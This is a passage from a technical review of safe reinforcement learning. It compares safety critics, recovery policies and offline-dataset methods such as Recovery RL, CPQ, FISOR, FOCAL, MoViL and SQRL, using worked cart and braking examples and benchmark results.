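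But a correct prediction can still come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues count late warnings as failures of the recovery policy, and their settings allowed little advance warning. In the maze, γ was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15, so the critic could flag a certain failure at most two steps ahead. In the block task with the planner, the limit was six steps. A higher γ would have given earlier warnings, but when the team raised it too far, high risk estimates spread over so many states that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart.

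The surgical robot showed the opposite pattern. Every violation followed an action that the critic had accepted, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

### What public datasets contain

Researchers who don't want to stage failures can download existing data. Liu, Guo and colleagues released more than 75,000 simulated trajectories from 38 tasks in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes tasks in which a simulated car or a simple point robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and others in which walking robots have to stay within a speed limit. Other tasks involve driving in traffic. The collection is still in use, for example in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

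Liu and colleagues trained agents with seven safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gradually raised or lowered the permitted cost, and recorded what the agents did without steering them into obstacles. For the driving tasks, they also varied how aggressively the recorded car drove. They then merged the recordings and removed trajectories whose total cost and reward were close to those of many others. This makes the data more varied, but it also means the share of dangerous trajectories does not measure how often the agents got into danger.

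Each transition has a cost that marks violations. In the driving tasks, the car incurs a cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. The maximum total cost of a trajectory is between 40 and 400, depending on the task. When Liu and colleagues tested learning methods on the data, they set limits between 10 and 80 on an episode's total cost and called an agent safe if its average was below the limit, so an agent could violate the rules in every episode and still count as safe.

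These labels suit a critic that predicts cumulative cost. To train one that predicts the probability of any failure, a researcher would have to cut each trajectory at its first violation, so a trajectory with hundreds of violations would supply only one failure.

Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the transitions is unsafe, but their maximum costs give a rough idea of the extremes. If each violating step costs 1, the worst trajectory in the medium-difficulty driving tasks contains 50 violations in up to 1,000 steps, and the worst in a circling task with a car contains 400 in up to 500. But Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *MARVEL*, report that most state-action pairs in such datasets have zero cost.

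Methods that relied on a learned cost critic did poorly on this benchmark. One of them, CPQ, incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost in a task where a car has to press buttons. In the driving tasks, both its cost and its reward were close to zero. Liu and colleagues blame errors in the cost estimates. A slight underestimate can remove the penalty altogether, and an overestimate can stop the agent from doing anything useful. Imitating only the trajectories that stayed within the limit was safer in most tasks, although it earned less reward than imitating all of them.

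CPQ was also sensitive to wrong labels. The team relabelled 1, 5 or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. This reduced CPQ's reward and sharply raised its cost in the tasks with the car and the point robot. Adding correctly labelled data lowered the cost for most methods. These tests matter for training a critic on real logs, which may well contain labelling mistakes.

### A critic that assumes a skilled rescuer

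Another problem with pretraining a critic is that the task policy has not learned anything yet. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the policy to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and stops practising on them. They argue that the critic in *Recovery RL* measures the safety of such a beginner and so blocks too much. Thananjeyan's team defines its critic for the combined policy, including the recovery policy's interventions, but the combined policy's safety also depends on how well the task policy performs.

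Zhang and colleagues' alternative, DEA-RRL, trains the critic to predict failure under the recovery policy alone, so the training target assumes the safest continuation that policy can produce. Ideally, the critic blocks an action only if it leads to a dead end, their term for a state from which failure is unavoidable.

They prove that this works if the environment has no randomness and every doomed state leads to failure within H steps. From a safe state, the best recovery policy can avoid failure forever, so the risk is 0. A move into a doomed state has a risk of at least γᴴ, so a filter that only allows risks below γᴴ blocks all such moves. For the braking car at speeds up to 10, H is 9, which gives a threshold of 0.39 with γ = 0.9. Their labels refer to the next state, so "hold" at 54 metres scores 0.39, not 0.35. This equals the threshold, so the filter blocks it. The proof doesn't cover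 random environments, so in practice they lower the threshold to allow for randomness and errors in the critic.

Their training data included a million transitions from an agent that had learned without any safety measures. Because this agent's failures tended to look alike, they added a million transitions from an agent that acted at random. They then kept only the 100 transitions before each violation, reasoning that the rest had little to do with safety.

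The tests used five simulated navigation tasks, in which each episode ended at the first violation:

| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Violations in training, Recovery RL | Violations in training, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
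| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

For comparison, an agent without constraints caused 12,375 violations in PointGoal1. Most of the gain over Recovery RL is in reward, which is expected because the filter blocks less. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to make all methods about equally safe after training, but the match was rough. In CarGoal1, the trained DEA-RRL agent failed in 9.1% of test episodes and the Recovery RL agent in 4.3%. In DoggoGoal1, the rates were 4.8% and 22%, respectively.

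The difference in caution was clearest when each pretrained critic and recovery policy was attached to an agent that had already learned DynamicEnv without constraints. The recovery policy from Recovery RL took over in 67% of steps, and the one from DEA-RRL took over in 24%.

DEA-RRL also stops updating the critic and the recovery policy once the agent starts learning its task. The same proposed action then always leads to the same response, so the task policy learns in a stable environment. The block experiment in *Recovery RL* gives some support to this choice, since removing updates did little harm there. However, freezing the critic preserves its errors. On the surgical robot, the critic had accepted the action before every violation, and a frozen critic would have kept accepting the same actions.

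### When pretraining holds the agent back

Chen and colleagues found that pretraining can even make an agent learn more slowly. They trained a policy, a reward critic and a cost critic on a fixed dataset, then let the agent continue learning in the environment. In BallCircle, a task from the public collection, the pretrained agent did worse than one that started from scratch. The pretrained agent's cost stayed far below the limit of 20, but its reward barely improved.

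Their explanation is that most actions in the dataset have zero cost, while offline methods raise the estimated cost of actions outside it to keep the policy away from them. A critic trained this way assigns low costs to almost everything in the data and high costs to everything else, so an agent that relies on it has little incentive to try new actions.

The critic also ranked actions poorly. Chen and colleagues compared its estimates with the actual costs that followed when the agent acted, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For situations from the critic's own training data, the correlation was 0.17 in BallCircle and −0.43 in another task, CarRun. In CarRun, the critic therefore tended to give higher costs to safer actions.

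This seems to contradict *Recovery RL*, where pretraining was the most valuable part. One likely reason is that *Recovery RL* staged failures close to the danger and did not raise the estimates for actions missing from the data, while the benchmark data consist mostly of harmless steps. The critics' uses may also matter, since *Recovery RL* used its critic to decide when the recovery policy should take over, while the other critic shaped the task policy itself. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

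Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, corrects the critics before the agent acts. It keeps the pretrained policy fixed and retrains both critics on the same dataset, without the extra cost for missing actions. An added term raises the reward and cost estimates where the policy is uncertain, so the agent has more reason to explore there but the cost critic remains cautious. The cost critic's rank correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.83 in BallCircle and from −0.43 to 0.49 in CarRun. For randomly chosen situations, which the dataset may not include, it rose only to 0.36 and 0.13, respectively.

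The weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, needs a correction as well. In BallCircle, offline training with one method ended with λ at about 1,500, while learning in the environment needed about 0.65. If the agent keeps the old value, it hardly dares to move, and if it starts from 0, it exceeds the limit for a long time before λ catches up. Marvel therefore adjusts λ with a rule borrowed from control engineering:

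λ ← λ + Kₚ · e + Kᵢ · (sum of all e so far) + K_d · (change in e)

Here e is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. The first term reacts to the present excess, the second to an excess that persists, and the third to a cost that is rising or falling quickly. Marvel also increases Kₚ and Kᵢ while the average cost is above the limit and reduces them when it is below, so λ rises quickly at first and then settles.

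Both corrections were necessary. With only the retrained critics, the agent explored but took much longer to bring its cost down. With only the new rule for λ, it stayed almost as conservative as before. Together, the corrections gave rewards at least comparable to the alternatives across ten tasks. In BallCircle and a similar task with a car, the agent found a good policy in fewer than 15 updates, with three episodes of experience per update.

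During the first few updates, however, the cost often rose above the limit before λ brought it back down. This may be acceptable if the cost measures wear or mild speeding, but if one violation destroys the machine, a filter or a recovery policy has to be in place before the agent takes its first step.

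## Actions and states that the dataset does not contain

A filter or a recovery policy compares actions by their estimated risk, so it can protect the agent only if those estimates are right. Some of the actions will be out-of-distribution, meaning that they rarely or never appear in the training data for the given state. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the critic's errors on these actions, and the errors spread to its estimates for actions that the dataset covers well.

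### An unseen action at the edge

Suppose a log of cart rides covers both actions well at two or more steps from the drop, but at one step every driver chose "in". The learner trains a critic on this log with γ = 1, assuming the safest continuation. It computes targets only for recorded actions, so it never computes a target for "out" at one step. The network still outputs a risk estimate for that action, which depends on the initial parameters and on how the network generalises from other states. Say this estimate is 0.02, although the true risk is 1.

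Each time a recorded ride reaches one step from the drop, the learner looks up the lowest risk there and uses it in the target for the previous action. This should be the 0.111 for "in", but it is now the 0.02 for "out". Researchers call this training of estimates on other estimates bootstrapping, and here it carries the error outwards:

| Steps from the drop | "in", true | "in", learned | "out", true | "out", learned |
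|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 1 | 0.02 (no data) |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

Only one of the six entries lacks data, but all six are too low. With a threshold of 0.05, the filter now allows "out" at two steps. At one step it blocks "in" and allows "out", so the cart falls.

Even when a network's estimates are right on average, a policy that seeks low risk can choose actions whose risk is underestimated. Suppose ten unseen actions all have a true risk of 0.5, and the network's estimates for them are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.09 on average, and the policy will choose that action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason not to minimise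 over all possible actions when learning from a fixed dataset.

A common precaution is to train two critics and use the higher estimate, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. In the example with ten actions, this raises the lowest estimate from 0.09 to 0.27 if the two critics' errors are independent. That is still well below 0.5, and two critics trained on the same data will probably share some errors.

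During training, only actions can be missing, because the learner takes every next state from the dataset. When the agent acts, it can also reach states that the dataset lacks, where even the estimates for ordinary actions are guesses. Theoretical guarantees usually assume that this problem does not occur. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) assumes that, for some fixed number C, no policy under consideration visits any situation more than C times as often as the dataset does. No such C exists if a policy sometimes goes "out" at one step from the drop and the dataset contains no example of that move there.

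### Raising the estimate for unfamiliar actions

One remedy is a conservative critic, which overestimates risk where data are scarce. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for rewards that lowers the estimated reward of actions the policy favours and raises that of recorded actions. This keeps the policy from choosing actions for high rewards that the data don't support. A cautious estimate of risk is a high one, so they reversed the sign, which raises the estimated risk of actions the policy favours and lowers that of recorded actions.

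Their training loss has two parts. For a single state, with a separate table entry for each action, it is

α · Σ (β(a) − π(a)) · Q(a) + ½ · Σ β(a) · (Q(a) − T(a))²

Both sums run over the actions. T(a) is the usual target from the critic's equation, π(a) is the probability that the current policy chooses a, β(a) is the action's frequency in the data, and α is a weight. The first part raises the estimate for an action if the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, and lowers the estimate if the policy chooses it less often. The second part pulls each estimate towards its target.

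At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

α(β(a) − π(a)) + β(a)(Q(a) − T(a)) = 0

Dividing by β(a) gives

Q(a) = T(a) + α(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

Suppose α = 0.05 and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. If one action makes up a tenth of the data and the other makes up the rest, the estimated risk of the rare action rises by 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.2, while that of the common action falls by about 0.02. A common action with a true risk of 0.06 would then have an estimated risk of about 0.04 and pass a filter with a threshold of 0.05.

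The critic overestimates risk on average, but not for every action. The added risk averages zero when weighted by the frequencies in the data, but when weighted by the policy's probabilities it is α times the sum of (π(a) − β(a))²/β(a), which is never negative and is 0.089 in the example. The next target includes this policy-weighted average, so overestimates build up from step to step. With 0.089 added in every state and γ = 0.99, the total would reach almost 9, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the estimates at 1.

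If an action never appears in the data, β(a) is 0 and no target limits the action's estimate, which rises to the cap as long as the policy has some chance of choosing the action. "Out" at one step from the drop would then get an estimate of 1, which is its true risk, but a harmless action that nobody had tried would also get 1. If the policy never chooses the action either, its estimate stays at whatever the network happens to output.

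### What the conservative critic achieved

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method while the agent was still collecting data, although a fixed dataset can supply the first examples. They used five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. A robot arm had to push a block across a table, without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another. In the last task, a four-legged robot that could already stand had to learn to walk without falling.

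They compared the critic with an unconstrained agent, an agent with a fixed penalty for failure, an earlier constrained method, and a safety critic that measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 networks. Their critic cut the failure rate by 50% in the best case relative to earlier safe methods, with comparable or better reward, but each result averages only four runs. The 20-network critic also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

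It is less clear how much of this came from the formula above. Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, even though the formula makes the correction a hundred times larger at 5 than at 0.05. Most of the data came from recent versions of the policy, so π(a) and β(a) were probably close, which would make the correction small for any α.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues permitted a failure rate of 3%. With γ = 0.99, their rule never sets the threshold above 0.0003, so even a slight overestimate makes the filter reject an action. They note that a critic that greatly overestimates risk would keep the agent from acting at all. To prevent this, the agent tries at most 100 actions and then takes the one with the lowest estimate. The order of the estimates may therefore have mattered more than their size.

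Failures also remained when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted failure rate to zero. The threshold can't be positive then, so the agent almost always took the action that looked safest. The remaining failures must have come from ranking the actions wrongly or from states where none of the sampled actions was safe. They mainly blame the critic's errors early in training, and report that failures dropped quickly after about 500 episodes.

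### A guarantee that needs a very small number

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is the sampling error in the measured rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ limits how much one update may change the policy. ε_C is the largest change in risk, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step.

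Their experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400 times ε_C. Unless Δ lowers it, the bound falls below 1 only if ε_C is less than about 0.0007. ε_C would have to be that small even in the worst state, where a small change in steering can determine whether the robot falls. Since they can't calculate ε_C before the update, they use the limit ε_C ≤ 2, which makes the last term about 2,800.

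The overestimate Δ could in principle cancel this term. With ε_C = 2, the proof requires Δ to be at least 28. But if all risk estimates lie between 0 and 1, Δ can't exceed 2, so the experiments could not have met the condition. Another theorem, that total failures grow only with the square root of the amount of data, drops the same two terms, so it also needs Δ to outweigh the last one. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, not the bound.

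The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the filter. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 100 attempts breaks this assumption early in training, when the agent is most likely to fail.

### Constraints-penalised Q-learning

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), published by Xu and colleagues in 2022, learns from a fixed dataset and assigns high costs to out-of-distribution actions. It also uses the cost critic to screen actions while improving the policy. Tayal and colleagues object that the large artificial costs can distort the critic's values and make it generalise worse.

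CPQ exceeds the cost limit in some tasks on the public benchmark and is too cautious in others, as Liu and colleagues had found. In Keswani and colleagues' tests, its cost was 40 times the limit in one of the button-pressing tasks. In all nine driving tasks it stayed within the limit but earned less reward than the worst trajectory in the dataset.

Assigning high costs to unseen actions does little harm if the critic assumes the safest continuation and the data contain a safe action in every state. In the cart example, raising the value of "out" at one step to 1 makes the learner use "in" there, which restores the correct values. The high costs cause problems when the critic instead follows the current policy's choices, because these artificial costs then also enter the targets for recorded actions.

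### Learning only from recorded actions

Another approach is to evaluate the critic only on recorded actions during training. FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, trains a hazard critic this way, using a version of the reachability value with its sign reversed. As Keswani and colleagues describe the method, a state gets the label −1 if it has no cost and 25 if it has any. A positive output from the critic means that the agent can't avoid a violation.

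The critic needs the value of the safest action in each next state. FISOR estimates it from recorded actions alone, by fitting the state's value V(s) to the hazards Q(s, a) of those actions. With the usual setting, an error counts nine times as much if V(s) is above Q(s, a) as if it is below, which pulls V(s) towards the lowest hazards in the data. As the weighting becomes completely one-sided, V(s) approaches the lowest recorded hazard.

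At a ratio of nine to one, it stays well above that. Suppose a share q of the recorded actions in a state has hazard −1, and the others lead straight to a violation, with hazard 25. The two pulls on V(s) balance when

0.9 · q · (V + 1) = 0.1 · (1 − q) · (25 − V)

V is zero when q is about 0.74. The critic therefore classifies the state as safe only if at least about three quarters of the recorded actions there were safe, although a careful agent would need only one safe action.

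The large label also lets a critic with perfect data detect an inevitable violation up to 324 steps ahead when γ = 0.99, compared with 68 steps if the label were 1. The discount is therefore less harmful than in the braking-car examples.

Tayal and colleagues apply the same kind of regression to a control barrier function. They set the barrier value of a state to the smaller of its current distance to failure and the best value the agent can reach one step later. Finding that best value would require considering actions that the log does not contain. Using only the logged action avoids this problem but makes the barrier too pessimistic, so they use unequal weights in the regression to move the estimate towards the best recorded actions.

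They prove that following the exact update keeps the system in the safe set for one step, but only if there are no learning or approximation errors. The barrier depends only on the state, so it has no potentially wrong estimates for individual actions. When the controller runs, it can still choose a control that is not in the log. Safety then depends on the dynamics model and on how accurate the barrier is in that part of the state space.

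### Keeping the policy near the data

The policy must also not favour actions that the critic misjudges. FISOR uses a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and trains it mostly on recorded actions that look good. FOCAL, a method by Keswani and colleagues, replaces the diffusion model with a faster network. This network learns to reproduce recorded actions, but each training example also pushes it slightly towards more reward if the hazard critic rates the situation as safe, and towards less hazard otherwise.

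These pushes can take the policy to actions outside the data. Keswani and colleagues prove that the distance is limited if the critic's estimates don't change too sharply between similar actions. However, the limit applies only to the actions used as training targets, not to those the finished policy generates.

FOCAL therefore checks again when the agent acts. It generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that the hazard critic rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. Near the boundary of the safe region, it draws candidates from a narrower range so that they look more like typical recorded actions. In a task where a car drives to a goal, this narrowing lowered the cost to 0.80 times the limit. With any of three fixed ranges, the cost was between 1.36 and 1.63 times the limit, even though the same critic screened the candidates.

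### Removing unsafe states layer by layer

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) replaces the numerical hazard with a series of yes-or-no questions. Its method, MoViL, starts with all states that are not failures. It then removes states from which no action leads to a state in the set, and repeats this step with the smaller set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least k steps.

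In the braking car example, the ninth round removes the doomed state at 44 metres, while a perfect calculation never removes the state at 54 metres.

When it learns from a log, MoViL trains a classifier in each round to predict what share of the recorded actions in a state lead into the current set. It keeps the state if the predicted share is at least 10%, much lower than the three quarters required in the FISOR example. If only 5% of drivers braked at 54 metres, the classifier would still wrongly reject the state. To limit such mistakes, MoViL always keeps a recorded state in round k if at least k safe steps followed it in the log. Without this rule, the average cost rose and the reward fell on eight test tasks.

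A higher minimum share is not always safer. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising the share from 0.5% to 20% reduced both the cost and the reward. At 30%, the reward fell further, but the cost rose again.

Wang and Zhang prove that MoViL finds a truly safe set if the system has no randomness, the data contain enough safe actions in every state of that set, and the classifier's errors are small. If the minimum share is 10%, the classifier must give every doomed state still in the set a share below 10%. This includes states that the log never visited, where a network's errors are hardest to check.

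Measured against a numerical solution for a simulated car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle, MoViL had a miss rate of 0.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. FISOR missed no dangerous states but had a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, which is consistent with the caution of its unequal weights. The 200,000 training transitions included many starts near the obstacle and a wide range of random steering, so the test shows that MoViL works with good coverage but doesn't show whether it handles gaps in the data.

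### Benchmark results

Keswani and colleagues used the public collection of Liu and colleagues, as did Wang and Zhang. In each cell below, the first number is the average reward, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest trajectory rewards in the dataset. The second is the average cost divided by the cost limit.

| Tasks and source | Cost limit | CPQ | FISOR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
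| 9 navigation and speed-limit tasks, Keswani and colleagues | 10 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.33 / 0.39 | FOCAL: 0.47 / 0.39 |
| 8 running and circling tasks, Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.39 / 0.10 | FOCAL: 0.54 / 0.17 |
| 8 running and circling tasks, Wang and Zhang | 10 | 0.33 / 3.10 | 0.43 / 0.17 | MoViL: 0.56 / 0.04 |
| 9 driving tasks, Keswani and colleagues | 5 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.25 | FOCAL: 0.35 / 0.70 |
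| 9 driving tasks, Wang and Zhang | 10 | −0.06 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.38 | MoViL: 0.58 / 0.03 |

FOCAL and MoViL kept their average cost within the limit on every task. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR except in the driving tasks, where it earned about the same reward at almost three times the cost. Its average cost in those tasks counts as safe but is still 3.5 units per episode. Kushwaha and colleagues report that their method, which uses a diffusion policy and the higher of two cost critics' estimates, stayed below half the limit on 12 tasks from the same collection.

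The different limits make it hard to compare FOCAL with MoViL. The CPQ figures also raise doubts about the older methods' results. In five of the eight running and circling tasks, both papers report the same reward and cost for CPQ to two decimals, although one paper's limit is twice the other's, so some of the numbers were probably not remeasured under each paper's own limit.

MoViL's good results come partly from its policy, which imitates the most rewarding fifth of the trajectories whose total cost was at most 10. The critic only decides when to replace an action. In the running and circling tasks, the imitation policy by itself earned the highest reward, with a cost close to the limit, and the critic reduced that cost. MoViL also did about as well when its safety networks received only a quarter of the data, but the imitation policy and the cost critic still had all of it.

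### Sparse data near the boundary

An average cost says little about how often the critic is wrong. Keswani and colleagues therefore recorded which executed actions their critic had rated as safe and whether a violation followed later in the episode:

| Task | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% |

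The policy may have caused some of these misses, since a safe action counts as a miss if the agent makes a mistake later. The circling car also has a cost of zero in the main results, so its violations here presumably come from a different evaluation. Even so, the error rates are high for a critic whose agent stays within the limit on every task.

Keswani and colleagues warn that the critic can become too cautious or allow violations if the dataset contains too little data around the boundary between safe and unsafe states. They don't claim that FOCAL keeps the agent safe in every state.

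To test this, they kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost in three tasks where a walking robot has to obey a speed limit. The agent caused no violations in any of them. Its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 in one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 in another, and barely changed in the third. But caution is an easy answer in these tasks because the robot can always obey the limit by moving slowly, whereas caution can't help a car that is already braking too late.

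The remaining trajectories had average costs between 10 and 19, so the critic's training data still included some violations. Trajectories without any cost made up less than 3% of the original datasets, too few to train on.

### A log without failures

Companies that run machines well may have large logs that contain no failures. Such a log still contains some information about risk. If 1,000 cart rides end without a fall, the drivers' true fall rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The careful driver who starts three steps from the drop falls in 0.14% of rides, so about a quarter of 1,000-ride logs from this driver would contain no falls. In a system without randomness, each ride without a failure also proves that none of the states it visited were doomed, at least for as long as the recording lasted.

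This evidence covers only the actions the drivers took. A platform that ends in a drop and one that ends in a painted line on a level floor produce the same log if the drivers always turn back before the edge. No learning method can determine from such logs, however many it receives, whether the action "out" is fatal or harmless when taken one step from the edge.

The methods above react to such a log in different ways. FISOR and FOCAL give every state the label −1, so their hazard critics learn that everything is safe. MoViL never finds a reason to remove a state. Any protection then comes from the policy's imitation of the data, not from the critic. In the conservative critic, the target T starts at zero for every action, which leaves

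Q(a) = α(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

This number depends only on how often the policy chooses the action and how often the action appears in the data. The critic outputs it as risk, although it measures how unfamiliar the action is.

Without other information, a designer who wants the critic to reject anything has to treat unfamiliar states and actions as unsafe. This assumes that the operators avoided dangerous actions, but they also avoided actions that were slow, expensive or unnecessary. Tayal and colleagues describe two earlier barrier methods with this weakness. One filters out states and actions that a model trained to imitate the operators would rarely produce, so it covers too little of the safe region if the demonstrations don't span all of it. The other penalizes uncertainty and greatly underestimates the size of the safe region.

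A critic trained only on the careful driver's rides would reject "out" both at the edge and fifty steps from the drop, because the driver never chose it in either place. A measured distance to failure can reduce this over-caution, as can synthetic failures, which some researchers generate with a model learned from the log.

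## Training in a simulator where failures are allowed

If every driver in a log turned back before the edge, the log doesn't show whether going over it is fatal. In a simulator, the learner can drive the cart over the edge to find out, and a failure uses only some computing time.

### What interaction adds

When the critic underestimates an action's risk, trying the action in the simulator corrects the estimate. For example, because the log was incomplete, a critic trained on it estimates the risk of moving "out" from one step away from the drop at only 0.02. The agent therefore chooses "out" in the simulator, falls, and records a transition whose target is 1. Further training then raises all six estimates.

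Overestimates of risk are harder to correct. If the critic rates a harmless action's risk above the threshold, the filter blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data needed to correct the estimate. The estimate improves only if the agent sometimes acts without the filter, or if the network generalises from similar actions the agent has tried.

Labels are also easier to produce in a simulator. Thananjeyan's team had to train a network to detect collisions on their surgical robot, but a simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can compute the failure indicator exactly.

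After a failure, the program can reset the simulator to the start or to any other saved state. *SAC-Loco* (2025) uses such resets to label states for a four-legged robot. While the robot walks under disturbances, the program saves the last 151 observations before each failure. It trains a recovery policy starting from these states, then resets the simulator to each one, runs the policy, and records whether the robot recovers. A classifier learns to predict the result.

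A simulator helps identify doomed states. If a recorded driver holds his speed 54 metres from the line and then crosses it, the states at 54 and 44 metres get the same label. Restarting the simulated car in each state and braking shows that only the state at 44 metres was doomed. The labels still depend on the recovery policy, since a state counts as doomed if that policy fails from it, even if a better policy would succeed.

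### Practising on an easier task

Srinivasan and colleagues built a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) on this kind of practice. In the first phase, pre-training, SQRL trains the critic while the agent learns an easy task in an environment where failures are acceptable. In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent learns a harder task while the critic filters its actions.

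Pre-training alternates between unfiltered and filtered practice. For a set number of steps, the task policy acts without the filter, and the learner trains it on all the transitions collected this way. The training algorithm is soft actor-critic, which maximises

E[Σ r(s, a) + α · H(π(· | s))]

Here r is the reward, α is a weight, and H is the entropy of the policy π, which measures how randomly the policy chooses actions. The entropy term keeps the policy trying different actions, including dangerous ones.

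The learner then switches the filter on, collects a few complete episodes, and adds them to a smaller store of recent filtered episodes. The critic learns only from this store.

During the filtered episodes of pre-training, the agent chooses actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and three candidate actions have estimated risks of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.4, the agent takes the one rated 0.09. If its true risk is much higher, the resulting failures raise the estimate above the threshold and the filter starts blocking the action. If the action is harmless, its estimate falls, and the estimates for similar actions just above the threshold will probably fall too. The action rated 0.01 would be less informative, because the filter would allow it even if its true risk were five times as high. The agent does not try the action rated 0.4, so this sampling corrects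 overestimates near the threshold but not far above it.

### Why the critic learns from filtered episodes

Filtered episodes keep an agent's reckless early behaviour from making cautious actions look dangerous. The cart shows how large the effect can be. Take SQRL's default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, and a beginner who chooses "in" or "out" at random. With the filter on, he chooses at random among the actions it allows. The exact risks are:

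| Action | Random driver without filter | Random driver with filter |
|---|---|---|
| "in" at 1 step | 0.197 | 0.098 |
| "out" at 1 step | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| "in" at 2 steps | 0.088 | 0.019 |
| "out" at 2 steps | 0.314 | 0.068 |
| "in" at 3 steps | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| "out" at 3 steps | 0.141 | 0.031 |

A critic that learned the first column would reject "out" at all three distances and "in" at one step, while one that learned the second column would reject only "out" at one step. Rejecting that one action is enough to keep every other risk in the second column below the threshold.

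However, those risks are discounted, so with these settings the critic can flag an inevitable failure at most six steps ahead. With the filter, the driver keeps drifting back to the edge and falls, on average, 100 steps after first reaching the last position before the drop, compared with 10 steps without the filter.

In their implementation, Srinivasan and colleagues collected episodes with the filtered policy but computed each training target with a next action from the unfiltered policy, which gave up part of the advantage of filtered data. They did this because the critic was too pessimistic at the start of training and rejected most safe actions. In the cart example, this would bring back the first column, which describes the unfiltered driver. However, the targets use the current unfiltered policy, which should fall less often than the early ones.

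They also compared the method with and without continuing to train the critic on new episodes. When the critic kept training, their simulated four-legged robot fell less often during pre-training and earned more reward during fine-tuning, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

### Results on harder tasks

During fine-tuning, the filter checks every action, and a penalty on estimated risk moves the policy towards actions that the filter allows. The published algorithm updates the policy and the penalty's weight but no longer updates the critic, so the critic's errors remain. The threshold and the discount must also be chosen during pre-training, since trying bad values on the target task would cause failures.

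In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way around them, while random noise disturbed its movements. After 50,000 steps of pre-training, the SQRL agent fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes during fine-tuning. Agents trained with the other methods also learned good policies eventually, but only the SQRL agent was safe while learning.

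The four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s for 500,000 steps and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and about three times as often with plain soft actor-critic. It also learned faster and more steadily with SQRL, because every fall ended an episode early and performance with soft actor-critic repeatedly collapsed.

In the third task, a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to rotate a cube without dropping it. It practised quarter turns for a million steps and then had to rotate the cube an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain soft actor-critic rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filtered policy as overly cautious. One likely reason is that the larger rotation needs movements that were rare during pre-training, and the critic could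 no longer learn that they were safe.

These failure rates exclude failures during pre-training. The comparison with plain soft actor-critic is still fair because both methods had the same pre-training. The target tasks were also simulated, so the results show only that a critic can carry over from one simulated task to another. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

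They also tested whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the pits with a threshold of 0.05, but went straight between them, despite the noise, with a threshold of 0.2. It made the same choices across repeated trials. Part of the difference may come from how early the critic flags danger. With the discount of 0.65 listed for this task, the critic flags an inevitable fall up to six steps ahead at a threshold of 0.05, but only three steps ahead at 0.2.

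### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability below the threshold. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis but not for the experiments:

- The critic's estimates are exact for every state and action in its experience.
- If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability above the threshold.
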